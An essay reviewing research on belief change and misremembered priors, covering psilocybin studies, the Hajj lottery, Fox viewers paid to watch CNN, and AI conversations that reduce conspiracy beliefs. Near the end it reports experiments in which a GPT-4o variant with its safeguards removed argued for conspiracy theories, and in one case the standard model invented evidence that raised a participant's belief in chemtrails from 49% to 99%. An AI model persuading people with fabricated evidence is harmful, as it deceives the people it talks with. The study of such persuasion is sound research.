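| Experiment | Article | Original belief | Belief after reading | Recalled original belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (128 students) | Agreed with student | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| First (128 students) | Opposed student | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Second (117 students) | Agreed with student | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |
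| Second (117 students) | Opposed student | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |

In the first experiment, students who read an opposing article shifted their opinions by 1.8 points on average but remembered a shift of only 0.4. They were unaware of about three quarters of the change. The second experiment gave almost the same result.

Part of this error is a statistical artefact. The researchers picked people with strong opinions, and anyone who forgets a strong answer will tend to guess a milder one. Students who read an article they agreed with also did this. But the researchers assigned the articles at random, so the extra error among those who read an opposing article must come from what they read. The article seems to have affected their memories only by changing their beliefs. How well they understood and remembered the article made no detectable difference.

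Errors like these make it less reliable to ask people whether they have changed their minds. Wolfe and Williams give the example of research on whether reading arguments from both sides makes people's views more extreme. Most of the evidence that it does comes from studies in which people reported how their attitudes had changed. When researchers compare people's ratings from before and after reading, they tend not to find this effect.

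Memories of political opinions are biased in the same way. Wolfe and Williams cite a 1986 study by Markus as an early example. *2016 election study uncovers surprising unconscious memory shifts among voters* (Lubag, 2023) describes a more recent study of 602 American voters, who often remembered their past opinions as closer to their current ones than they had been.

Some people may have had little earlier opinion to remember. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) describe the political scientist Philip Converse's finding that people's answers to some survey questions varied almost randomly over time, a pattern he called "non-attitudes". Wolfe and Williams likewise suspect that some students formed their opinion of spanking only when they first saw the question. A teacher who has barely thought about phone bans might record a credence of 30% on Monday and 45% on Tuesday. By comparing the two,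 she would at least learn how stable her credence was before her year at the school began.

### Whether the distortion needs a motive

In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross proposed an explanation that doesn't assume people are motivated to remember their opinions a particular way. As Wolfe and Williams describe it, people trying to recall an old opinion start from their present one and consider how likely it is to have changed. If they assume that opinions of this kind are stable, they give an answer close to what they think now. This works well unless they have changed their minds.

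Much of the evidence fits this account. Few of the students who read about spanking had children, and the researchers chose the topic partly because they expected students to be relatively uncommitted on it. In the first German study, people's memories of how satisfied they had been with their lives depended almost entirely on how satisfied they were now. Even when people recalled what time of day they had filled in the old survey, their answers followed the time at which they were filling in the new one (0.22) about as closely as the actual time (0.18). *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy* (2025) found a similar influence of present levels on people's memories of how productive or stressed they had been while working from home. Those memories were inaccurate, but participants still had a fairly reliable sense of the trend.

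The opposite errors of vaccinated and unvaccinated people are harder, though still possible, to explain without motive. People who can't remember how worried they were in 2020 may infer it from their later decision about the vaccine, concluding that they were worried if they got vaccinated and that they weren't if they refused. People who care a lot about their vaccination status might rely on this clue more. Sprengholz and colleagues think their results support an explanation based on motive, but acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of identity on memory from the effect of memory on identity.

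Economists have found clearer evidence of motive by controlling whether people receive news they would prefer to forget. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020), participants took an IQ test and then learned whether they had ranked above or below each of three members of their group of ten. A computer picked the three at random, so people with the same rank could get good or bad news. Immediately afterwards, people raised their estimates of their rank if the news was good and lowered them if it was bad. A month later, the good news still affected their estimates, but the effect of the bad news had largely faded.

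In a separate experiment, Zimmermann found that people recalled bad news less accurately than good. Paying them much more for correct answers improved their recall, which suggests that they had suppressed the bad news but not entirely forgotten it. Telling people in advance that they would estimate their rank again in a month, for money, also made the effect of the bad news last longer. A credence recorded straight after an unwelcome lesson may differ from one recorded a month later, so this matters for posteriors as well as priors.

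In *Motivated False Memory*, Chew, Huang and Zhao (2020) tested how well people remembered their performance on individual IQ test questions. Months after taking the test, 1,143 people in Singapore and Beijing saw six questions with their answers. Two of the questions had not been in the test. Participants earned money for each correct memory of how they had done and lost money for each false one. They tended to forget their failures, to remember wrong answers as right ones, and to recall solving questions that had not been in the test.

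In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (2020), people who had divided money between themselves and strangers similarly tended to recall giving more than they had, even though they were paid for accurate answers. The error occurred mainly among those who had given less than they considered fair, and it disappeared when unfairness no longer threatened their self-image. It is hard to see why a threat to self-image would matter if people were only inferring the past from the present.

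But an old opinion about school phone bans usually doesn't reflect on a person as directly as a test score or a gift does. Motive probably matters more for opinions that people treat as part of who they are, such as political loyalties. Boeltzig, Schubotz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*, questioned 243 American voters a week before the 2024 presidential election and again about a week after it. On average, the voters correctly remembered whom they had wanted to win, but they remembered less accurately how fair they had expected the election to be. Trump voters thought it much fairer after he won, and they overestimated their earlier rating by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale.

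That error fits either explanation, but the Harris voters' answers don't fit a simple rule that recall follows present opinion. They thought the election had been less fair than they had predicted, so by that rule they should have recalled a lower prediction than they had made, but they recalled one slightly higher, by 0.18 points. Voters as a whole also remembered leaning towards a Harris win, though on average they had been unsure of the result. Hindsight bias would have pushed their memories towards Trump. Boeltzig and colleagues suggest, as an idea for future research, that people may adjust such memories to explain how they feel, so that a dejected Harris voter assumes she must have been hopeful.

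These results make it hard to correct a recalled prior by assuming that it is too close to the present view. Ross's theory also allows for errors in the other direction. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* explains that people who believe in stability exaggerate how similar they are to their past selves, while people who believe they should have changed exaggerate the difference. The teacher could understate how far her credence moved if she thinks she has always been sensible about phones, or overstate it if she thinks she learned a lot that year.

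## Psilocybin and belief: recalled starting points against recorded ones

People who take psychedelic drugs often report that the experience changed what they believe about God, the soul or the mind. But people who think a drug transformed them may remember their earlier views as further from their present ones than they were. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked people in one study to recall their earlier beliefs, and in another to record their beliefs before taking psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. The changes measured from recalled beliefs were large, while most of those measured from recorded beliefs were small or absent.

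### Conversions as people remember them

In 2020 and 2021 the researchers ran an online survey for people who felt that a psychedelic experience had changed their beliefs. Each respondent picked the experience that had changed them most, which had happened on average about eight years earlier. In a single sitting, they rated statements such as "The universe is conscious" from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). They gave each statement three ratings: one for about a month before the experience, one for about a month after it and one for the present.

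*A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness* (Nayak and Griffiths, 2022) reported the answers of the first 1,606 respondents. Of these, 33% remembered having agreed beforehand that some insects can have conscious experience, and 57% remembered agreeing afterwards. The figure rose from 26% to 61% for plants, and from 8% to 26% for rocks and other natural objects.

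The survey reached 2,374 people, who also said whether they had been believers (in God, a higher power or an "ultimate reality"), agnostics or non-believers. The share of believers rose from 29% to 59%, and the share of non-believers fell from 36% to 13%. Johns Hopkins Medicine's press release, *Johns Hopkins Researchers Explore the Concept of Belief Changes* (2022), presented these as increases in belief caused by a single experience. It also said participants rated their beliefs "from before to after", which a reader could easily take to mean that the researchers had questioned participants at both times.

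Other retrospective surveys have produced similar results. *Navigating groundlessness* cites one in which half of the atheists who had taken DMT, another psychedelic, said they were no longer atheists. In *Learning from boundlessness*, 65 people (72% of the sample) reported a shift in their worldview or their spiritual or religious beliefs.

### The same questions asked beforehand

Nayak, White and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, recruited people who already planned to take psilocybin outside a laboratory. Their advertisement asked for help studying factors such as dose, mindset and setting, and did not mention beliefs. Participants answered questions before the experience and again two to three months after it, and answered some of them in between as well.

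Among the 657 people who answered the question about religious belief both times, the share of non-believers went from 24.4% to 25.4% and the share of believers from 46.1% to 46.6%. The table compares these answers with those people gave from memory in the full survey. The last two rows show average agreement, on a scale from −3 to +3, that various things can have conscious experience, and the recorded ratings in them come from 255 people.

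| | Recalled: before | Recalled: after | Recorded: before | Recorded: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-believers | 36% | 13% | 24.4% | 25.4% |
| Believers | 29% | 59% | 46.1% | 46.6% |
| Humans and other mammals are conscious | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Insects, fungi, plants and objects are conscious | −0.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Some beliefs did change in the recorded ratings. Average agreement that insects can be conscious rose from 0.85 to 1.38, and the average for plants rose from 0.64 to 0.95. Agreement also rose for fungi, apes and four-legged animals. These shifts were modest, at most about a third of a standard deviation. Participants' views on whether reality is purely physical, purely mental or divided between the two hardly changed.

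The bottom row shows most clearly why the starting point matters. Both groups ended at about 0.2, but people relying on memory placed their starting point much lower, so they described a rise of 1.1 points, about three times the recorded rise. On religious belief, the two groups differed at the end as well as at the start, so recalled starting points can't be the whole explanation.

### Whether memory made the difference

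Nayak and colleagues noticed that the recalled "before" ratings were lower than the recorded ones, and offered two explanations. People looking back may understate how strongly they used to believe. Alternatively, people who started with weaker beliefs may have had more room to change, and so been more likely to answer a survey about belief change. The two studies involved different people, so unlike the German pandemic study, they can't show what any one person misremembered.

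If the cause is faulty memory, the error is the opposite of most of those in the pandemic and spanking studies, where people remembered their old opinions as closer to their new ones than they really were. Ross's theory allows for both kinds of error. Someone who volunteers for a survey about belief-changing experiences presumably assumes that her beliefs have changed a lot, so she may overestimate the change when she works backwards from her present view.

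One odd result suggests that something of this kind happened. Only 80% of the respondents whose answers Nayak and Griffiths reported remembered having agreed, before the experience, that they were capable of conscious experience, while 97% agreed afterwards. In the prospective study, people rated the same statement at 2.62 out of 3 before taking psilocybin. It is hard to believe that a fifth of the survey's respondents had doubted that they were conscious. They may have exaggerated how much they had changed, or come to mean something grander by "conscious experience", in which case their understanding of the question changed rather than their belief. The statement's reference to "the person taking the survey right now" may also have confused them.

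The researchers also measured how mystical each experience was, using a questionnaire about feelings such as unity and contact with ultimate reality. In the survey, people with higher scores remembered larger changes in belief. But in the prospective study, where people filled in the questionnaire within three days of taking the drug, higher scores did not predict larger changes on any of the 15 measures. When people rate an experience and its effects years later, their overall impression of how important it was could influence both ratings.

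Other findings fit less well with an explanation based on memory. The remembered changes in attributing consciousness were no different for experiences within the past year, which ordinary forgetting should have affected less. People also did not remember changing their minds about free will or superstitions such as unlucky black cats. Nayak and Griffiths took the free will result as a sign that people were not simply saying what the researchers wanted to hear. But few people expect a psychedelic to change their opinion of black cats, so they might have remembered no change in that belief even if expectations shaped their memories.

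How the survey recruited people may matter more than memory. It excluded people who said they had not had a belief-changing experience, and asked the rest to choose the one that had changed them most. Respondents had taken psychedelics about 21 times on average, so many had a lot of experiences to choose from. The experiences they chose were also unusually intense, with an average score of 74% on the mystical questionnaire, compared with about 50% in the prospective study. Even people with perfect memories would have reported large changes if selected this way.

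Suppose one psilocybin experience in thirty turns a non-believer into a believer. Among the roughly 160 non-believers in the prospective study, that would produce about five converts. They would raise the overall share of believers by less than one percentage point, and a few people changing their answers in the other direction could cancel out that increase. A survey that advertised for people whose beliefs had changed could still consist largely of converts who all remembered their earlier beliefs accurately.

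The prospective study therefore shows that the survey's percentages are a poor guide to what a typical user should expect, though the people in the survey may still have had the conversions they reported.

### Who was left at the end

The prospective study also has selection problems. It can't measure change in people who recorded a prior but never gave a posterior, and only 8% of the 7,989 people who enrolled contributed to the comparison of religious beliefs. Some of the others may never have taken psilocybin. Others may have lost interest, or been too unsettled by the experience to fill in more questionnaires.

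Dropout on this scale could hide a moderate effect, but probably not one as large as the survey's, where the number of non-believers fell by nearly two thirds. Suppose the same proportion of non-believers in the prospective study changed their views, but only one in twenty of those who returned had done so. Those whose views had not changed would then have to be more than thirty times as likely to return as those whose views had. If only a tenth of all the non-believers had changed their views, they would need to be just half as likely to return as the others to produce the same one-in-twenty figure.

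Most participants had also used psychedelics before, so any conversions might have happened years earlier. Consistent with this, about a third of the people who had never taken a psychedelic called themselves believers at baseline, compared with roughly half of the experienced users, although people who already believe in a higher power may be more inclined to take psychedelics repeatedly. The later answers of the 172 newcomers are more informative. Their share of believers went from 33% to 34%, and their share of non-believers from 26% to 28%.

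Newcomers did change in other ways. Their agreement that the universe is conscious rose considerably more than experienced users' did, and they became somewhat less inclined to think everything is physical. The second result comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons. Still, a sample of only newcomers might have produced less reassuring results.

The study had no comparison group of people who didn't take psilocybin, which weakens its positive findings more than its negative ones. People who answer ten questions about which things are conscious may go on thinking about insects for weeks, with or without a drug. The share of believers stayed steady, and this could have hidden an effect of the drug only if something else made people less religious over the same few months, by just enough to cancel that effect.

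Non-users are not a perfect comparison either. In *Associations between psychedelic-related and meditation-related variables*, 7,484 of 13,012 people completed a second survey two months after the first. The 336 who used a psychedelic between the surveys differed from the others at the start in religiosity, politics, age and previous drug use. Comparing the two groups' later beliefs would therefore mix the drug's effects with the reasons people took it, a problem that random assignment avoids.

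### A prospective study that did find a shift

Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, also asked people about their beliefs in advance, and found that those beliefs changed. Participants answered questions a week before attending a psychedelic ceremony, such as a retreat where people drink the plant brew ayahuasca, and again four weeks and six months after it. The researchers combined nine of the questions into a score for "non-physicalist" belief, the belief that there is more to reality than the physical world.

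The score rose after the ceremony, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.33 at four weeks and 0.46 at six months. For people attending their first psychedelic session, the figures were 0.53 and 0.73. Everyone had recorded their starting point, so faulty memory of it can't explain these results.

Timmermann and colleagues divided the average change by the spread of people's changes, which gives larger effect sizes here than dividing by the spread of people's ratings, as Nayak and colleagues did. The conversion depends on how closely people's earlier and later scores correlate. If the correlation is about 0.75, which is roughly what the ceremony study's model suggests, 0.33 becomes about 0.23 and 0.46 becomes about 0.33. Both are still clearly larger than the near-zero changes in the later study.

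Attrition was severe here too. The paper describes 866 respondents, but the main comparisons use data from only 122 of them, and the comparisons for first-timers use data from 53. People who still answer questionnaires six months after a ceremony may be those it affected most.

The two studies also used different questions. Nayak and colleagues used four separate statements, each covering a general position in metaphysics. The ceremony questionnaire had several statements close to what people report from a psychedelic session, such as that there is another realm "that can be experienced or visited". Someone could come to agree with that after a vivid session without changing their answer about whether they believe in God.

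The setting may also matter. Only 2 to 4% of participants in the later study took psilocybin in a ceremony, too few to test whether ceremonies make a difference. In the earlier study, beliefs shifted more among people who had felt emotionally in sync with their group, and this link depended on how readily they conformed to their peers. Timmermann and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have picked up views from the people around them.

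Someone who reads the ceremony study before leaving for a retreat can predict which way her beliefs will probably move. By the martingale property, she should revise her credence now. If she expects only to absorb the group's opinions, she should instead distrust the credence she comes home with. A powerful sense that plants are alive may not be much better evidence than those opinions, since the drug might produce it about as often whether or not plants are conscious. Nayak and Griffiths say that the persistence of such beliefs neither supports nor undermines their validity.

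Timmermann and colleagues also report that people who had been firm materialists often gave up that position. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers classified people by their highest-rated position at the start, and anyone whose answers vary a little from week to week can fall out of a category without changing her mind. Firm dualists, who believe that mind and matter are separate, also moved, with 37% shifting to a mixed position or none.

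### Controlled studies

The ceremony paper includes data from a randomised trial for depression. Thirty patients received two full doses of psilocybin, and 29 received the antidepressant escitalopram with two tiny doses of psilocybin. Non-physicalist belief rose significantly in the psilocybin group (*d* = 0.45) but not in the escitalopram group (*d* = 0.2). The difference between the groups was significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that any effect will be in the predicted direction. On the more usual two-tailed test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Patients could probably tell which treatment they were getting, so their expectations may have influenced their answers.

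*Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy* (Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 29 clergy who had never taken a psychedelic to receive psilocybin early or wait. Six months after screening, the 13 who had received it reported more positive changes in their religious practices and in their attitudes to their religion than the 16 who were waiting. Random assignment makes the groups easier to compare, but the clergy who took psilocybin knew they had taken it and were judging its effects on themselves. A university audit found that two of the study's funders had taken part in the research without their conflicts of interest being properly disclosed or managed, and that one of them had led the qualitative analysis.

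Larger studies without random assignment don't point towards mass conversion. *Psychedelics linked to religious disaffiliation—but not spiritual change—in large-scale study* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of two British birth cohorts and a longitudinal survey of people in Britain and the United States. People who had used psychedelics were more likely to report leaving their religion, but no more likely to report spiritual change. Because people choose whether to take psychedelics, these results can't show what effect the drugs had.

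Comparing people who use psychedelics more and less often can easily mislead about the drugs' effects. *Prediction of hallucinogen persisting perception disorder and thought disturbance symptoms* reports that more frequent psychedelic use was associated with slightly higher scores on a measure of delusional thinking. But when the researchers followed people through a psychedelic experience, participants' scores fell and were still lower four weeks later.

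Researchers mostly agree that some people change their beliefs after taking psychedelics. Cheung and Yaden (2024), in *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*, say that such changes happen, but that the prospective results make the issue look less pressing than it first seemed. Yaden also worked on the prospective study. Their reading is reasonable for religious identity after psilocybin in everyday settings. For first-time users and for ceremonies, the recorded evidence suggests some shift in other metaphysical beliefs, though its size is uncertain. The most direct test of memory would be to ask people who recorded their beliefs beforehand to recall them several years later, without looking at their original answers.

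### What agreement ratings leave out

All the main comparisons use agreement ratings or broad labels, not probabilities. "Somewhat agree" might mean a credence of 55% for one person and 80% for another. It might also mean that someone is sure of part of a statement and rejects the rest. Without a credence from before and after the experience, nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio a person implicitly gave it, or tell whether she revised too much.

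Converting ratings into percentages loses more information. Nayak and Griffiths counted anyone above the midpoint as agreeing, so moving from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" about insects counted as much as moving from one end of the scale to the other. Moving from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree" didn't affect the percentage. The rise from 33% to 57% could therefore reflect mostly small changes or mostly large ones. The religious labels are even coarser. A woman whose credence in God rose from 2% to 20% might call herself a non-believer both times, and the researchers would record no change.

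In *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)*, Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues (2025) used a measure closer to a credence. Eleven volunteers each named a negative belief about themselves and rated how certain they were of it from 0 to 100. Four weeks after a full dose of psilocybin, their average certainty was 50, down from 72 before the dose. It had barely changed after an earlier 1 mg dose, but everyone received the doses in that order, which may have affected the results.

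These ratings were not probabilities, because zero meant "not at all certain" rather than "certainly false". A rating of 50 might come from someone who thought her belief as likely to be false as true, or from someone who still thought it probably true but held it less firmly. If the ratings had been probabilities, someone who went from 72% to 50% would have moved from odds of about 2.6 to 1 to even odds. She would in effect have treated the experience as about 2.6 times as likely if her belief was false as if it was true, and she could have asked whether a day on psilocybin deserved that much weight.

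## Pilgrimage, television and AI dialogue: experiences assigned at random

A recorded prior lets people measure how far their belief moved, but not how far it would have moved anyway. The prospective psilocybin study could not estimate the latter because it followed only people who took the drug. Estimating it requires a control group of similar people who answer the same questions without having the experience.

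Suppose 200 teachers record their credence that phone bans raise exam results, and the average is 30%. A coin toss then decides which half will spend the year at schools with bans. In July, the average credence in that half is 40%, a rise of 10 points. But the average among the teachers at schools that allow phones has also risen, by 7 points to 37%, perhaps because both groups read about an encouraging study in the spring. The best estimate is that the year under a ban accounts for only 3 of the 10 points.

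The likelihood ratios change in the same way. Going from 30% to 40% multiplies the odds by about 1.56, and going from 30% to 37% by about 1.37. Dividing the first by the second leaves a factor of 1.14 for the year under a ban, which is weak evidence. A teacher who looked only at her own card would attribute the full 1.56 to the year.

Teachers who choose a school with a ban may already be warming to the idea, so their credence might have risen faster than their colleagues' wherever they worked. The coin toss spreads such teachers about evenly between the groups, but some difference due to chance remains. If individual teachers' changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap between two groups of 100 will typically be off by nearly 3 points, so a gap of 3 could easily be chance. With 1,000 teachers in each group, the typical error would be about 0.9 points.

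### A lottery for the pilgrimage to Mecca

Malcolm X wrote from Mecca that what he had seen on the Hajj, the Islamic pilgrimage there, had forced him to rearrange much of his thinking. But he had broken with the Nation of Islam before he went, so his views might have changed without the journey. Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer (2009) use his case in *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* to illustrate why pilgrims' own accounts can't isolate the effect of the pilgrimage.

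The researchers found a better comparison in Pakistan, where the government allocates most of its Hajj visas by lottery. For the pilgrimage of January 2006, 134,948 people entered and 59% won. They interviewed 1,605 Sunni applicants from nine districts, both winners and losers, five to eight months after the pilgrimage.

The pilgrimage study recorded no priors. The lottery took place less than a month after the applicants' details became available, which left too little time for a survey. A survey just after the draw would not have worked either, because the winners were already preparing to go. The study therefore had to use the losers' later answers to estimate what the winners would have said if they had stayed at home. This is reasonable for group averages, because the draw appears to have been fair. Winners and losers did not differ detectably in education, age or any other characteristic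 on the application form.

Among the lottery's losers, 11% went on the Hajj anyway, mostly through private tour operators or special quotas, while 1% of the winners stayed at home. The researchers therefore compared winners with losers, because comparing pilgrims with non-pilgrims would have counted the most determined losers as pilgrims, and the groups would again have differed in more than whether they went. Winning raised the chance of going by 88 percentage points, so the researchers divided the difference between winners and losers by 0.88. A gap of 8.8 points would imply that going changed answers by about 10 points. Strictly, this estimate applies only to people who would go if they won and stay at home if they lost.

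| Answer | Without the Hajj | With the Hajj |
|---|---|---|
| Osama bin Laden's goals are incorrect | 6.8% | 13.1% |
| His methods are incorrect | 16% | 21% |
| Peace with India is important | 91% | 96% |
| Women are spiritually better than men | 11% | 17% |

The researchers also combined related questions into indices. Belief that different ethnic groups, sects and religions are equal rose by 0.13 standard deviations, which puts a typical pilgrim above about 55% of non-pilgrims. Observance of practices shared across the Muslim world, such as prayer and fasting, rose by 0.16, while belief in local South Asian customs fell by 0.10. Pilgrims did not become more hostile to the West or more willing to question unequal inheritance laws. The effects did not change significantly over the months of interviewing, but nobody knows whether they lasted for years.

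Pilgrims' opinions of other nationalities help to rule out that they had just become more generous in their answers. Their opinion of Indonesians, whom they reported observing more than any other foreign pilgrims except Saudis, rose by 0.32 standard deviations, while their opinion of Europeans did not change.

Clingingsmith and colleagues acknowledge that the Hajj may give pilgrims a religious standing that makes them more willing to voice opinions they already held. This explanation is harder to rule out. A man who had privately disapproved of bin Laden for years might say so to an interviewer only after returning from Mecca. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because only one group gained the standing. A private card should be less vulnerable, because the writer has no interviewer to worry about.

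The interviewers also reached more of the winners (66.5%) than of the losers (60.0%), which could have made the groups less comparable. The results barely changed when the researchers dropped the areas with the largest imbalance.

The lottery cannot show how any one pilgrim changed, because a small average effect could come from a slight shift in nearly everyone or a conversion in a few people. Without a recorded prior, a pilgrim who wanted to know how much his own beliefs had changed would have to rely on memory.

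### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran an experiment with both a control group and surveys taken beforehand. They paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its rival CNN. They explained in an interview, Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN. They surveyed people in these households twice before the experiment and asked who would be willing to watch CNN for money.

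A random draw put 304 of the remaining 763 people in the paid group and 459 in the control group, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. The paid group earned $15 an hour for four weeks, provided they passed quizzes on the programmes, and answered an average of 12.4 of 15 questions correctly. They watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week. CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that 92% of the sample identified as Republican.

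The experiment ran from 31 August to 25 September, during a presidential campaign and a pandemic, when opinions could have changed for many reasons. The researchers compared the two groups three days after the payments stopped. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that people paid to watch CNN were less likely to think that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots, or that activists would shoot more police officers if Joe Biden won. They were more likely to think that Donald Trump's campaign was neglecting COVID precautions at its rallies.

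Their broader attitudes to policing, race and climate change hardly changed. Ratings of Trump fell by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer", a scale of how warmly people feel towards someone. Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how people voted. The experience mostly changed beliefs about particular claims in the news. Someone who had recorded only her voting intention would have concluded that the month had not affected her.

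Because the researchers paid participants to watch CNN, participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The pattern of answers makes this less likely. Participants eager to please would probably have praised CNN, but their opinion of it did not improve. Their opinion of Fox changed instead. They disagreed more with the statement "If Donald Trump did something bad, Fox News would discuss it", by 0.20 standard deviations.

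This last change could matter more than any single news story, because it affects what a viewer should infer when Fox doesn't report something. If she thinks Fox would report a serious mistake by Trump 90% of the time, a month without such a report is ten times as probable if he made no mistake as if he made one. If she comes to think Fox would report it only 20% of the time, that likelihood ratio falls to 1.25, and she can infer very little from the lack of a report.

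CNN was selective too. Broockman and Kalla say it gave little coverage to Trump's success in getting Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to normalise relations. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version they published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, describes the changes as substantial learning about the topics CNN covered. That description seems fair for the ballot-fraud claim, which was false, but less clearly so for overall opinions of Trump, since viewers had replaced one partial selection of facts with another.

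Lempinen reports that two months later, the participants had almost completely returned to their old viewing habits and opinions. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, quotes the researchers as saying they saw some evidence that a few people kept watching CNN, but no large long-term change.

The fading doesn't show that the earlier answers were insincere. People may have forgotten what they learned, or heard Fox's side again every evening. A viewer who knew in September that she would go back to Fox could have predicted that her credences would drift back too. As in the example of the forgotten spaghetti, that prediction gave her no reason to change them in September. Anyone checking her own beliefs should therefore record a posterior twice, right after the experience and again a few months later.

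### Conspiracy theories and AI dialogue

The effect on the Fox viewers wore off, even though they had spent more than twenty hours with a new source of news. In experiments on conspiracy theories, a conversation of about eight minutes with an AI had a more durable effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, condensed each theory into one sentence. Participants then rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"), which is close to recording a credence.

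The researchers kept people who rated their theory at 50 or above and randomly assigned them to a treatment or control group. In the treatment group, the model received each person's theory, reasons and rating, and argued against the theory for three rounds. In the control group, the conversation was about the American medical system, experiences with firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs.

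In the first experiment, confidence in the chosen theory fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). After the conversation, 27% of the treatment group rated their theory below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. In the second experiment, confidence fell by 12.3 points more in the treatment group. Confidence in the control groups fell by only 1% of its starting level in the first experiment and 3% in the second.

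The control group mattered much more for beliefs the conversation had not covered. Participants in the first experiment also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. For theories they had initially believed, confidence fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and by 3.3 points in the control group, who had chatted about firefighters or pets, so about a third of the treatment group's drop would probably have happened anyway.

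The likely reason is regression to the mean. The researchers selected theories that a person had rated above 50, and some of those ratings were high by chance, so the next rating tended to be lower. The same can happen to a person who tests whichever belief feels strongest that day.

The researchers questioned people in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in their confidence since the end of the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their original ratings, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

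#### The correction and later experiments

In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that a corrected analysis gave results of similar size. In the data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted that September, the first sample has 748 people, down from 774. Their revised summary still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The more precise figures, such as 16.8 points, come from the original analysis and may have changed slightly.

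Independent replication is more reassuring than a reanalysis by the same team. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

Other experiments varied the conversation to see what made it work. *Just the facts* describes eight versions of the dialogue, tested on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that, in another experiment with 955 people, the conversations also worked on those who thought the model was human, so the effect did not depend on believing that the messenger was an AI.

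Researchers have also applied the method to new subjects. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tested it on some of the oldest conspiracy theories. ADL, the American organisation against antisemitism that supported the work, describes the reduction as durable. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment on theories about the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024, run with 789 people within days of the shooting. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can counter such theories before they become entrenched.

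#### Whether people were being polite

A participant who has just spent eight minutes hearing why she is wrong may lower her number to be agreeable. The control group doesn't rule this out, because its participants discussed cats and nobody tried to change their minds. The two-month follow-up is better evidence of a change in belief, because a participant who was only being polite would have had to remember her concession or make it again.

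*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that provide another argument against compliance as the explanation. Models argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. Both kinds of conversation changed people's stated beliefs, but in one experiment only the arguments against had much effect on which social media posts people said they would share. The researchers reason that people who were merely complying would have done so on both measures. This is suggestive, though someone might change her stated belief to please a researcher and still be unwilling to post a conspiracy theory under her own name.

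### When belief moves without learning

The 2026 experiments involved 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o from which they had removed nearly all the safeguards. Average confidence in the theory fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. The two effects were not significantly different in size, although very large changes were more common when the model argued against the theory.

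No group talked about something neutral. If confidence would have risen by one point anyway, the true effects would be a rise of 12.6 points and a fall of 13.1. The 25.7-point gap between the groups would stay the same.

The model argued a randomly assigned side, so the side it took carried no information about whether a theory was true. Averaged over the two groups, belief moved by less than one point, which looks much like the balance that the martingale property requires. But these people had mostly not learned whether their theories were true, so revisions can balance out on average even when people are responding to worthless evidence.

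One participant, who talked with the standard version of GPT-4o in the second experiment, gave a 49% rating to the claim that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. After the model supplied invented evidence, the rating rose to 99%. If the ratings are treated as probabilities, this change implies a likelihood ratio of about 100. A second conversation then corrected the false claims, and the rating fell to 10%. From the first two ratings alone, a reader could infer that something had strongly persuaded the participant, but not that the evidence was fabricated.

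In the first experiment, participants rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it debunked one, so feeling well informed was a poor sign that they had learned something.

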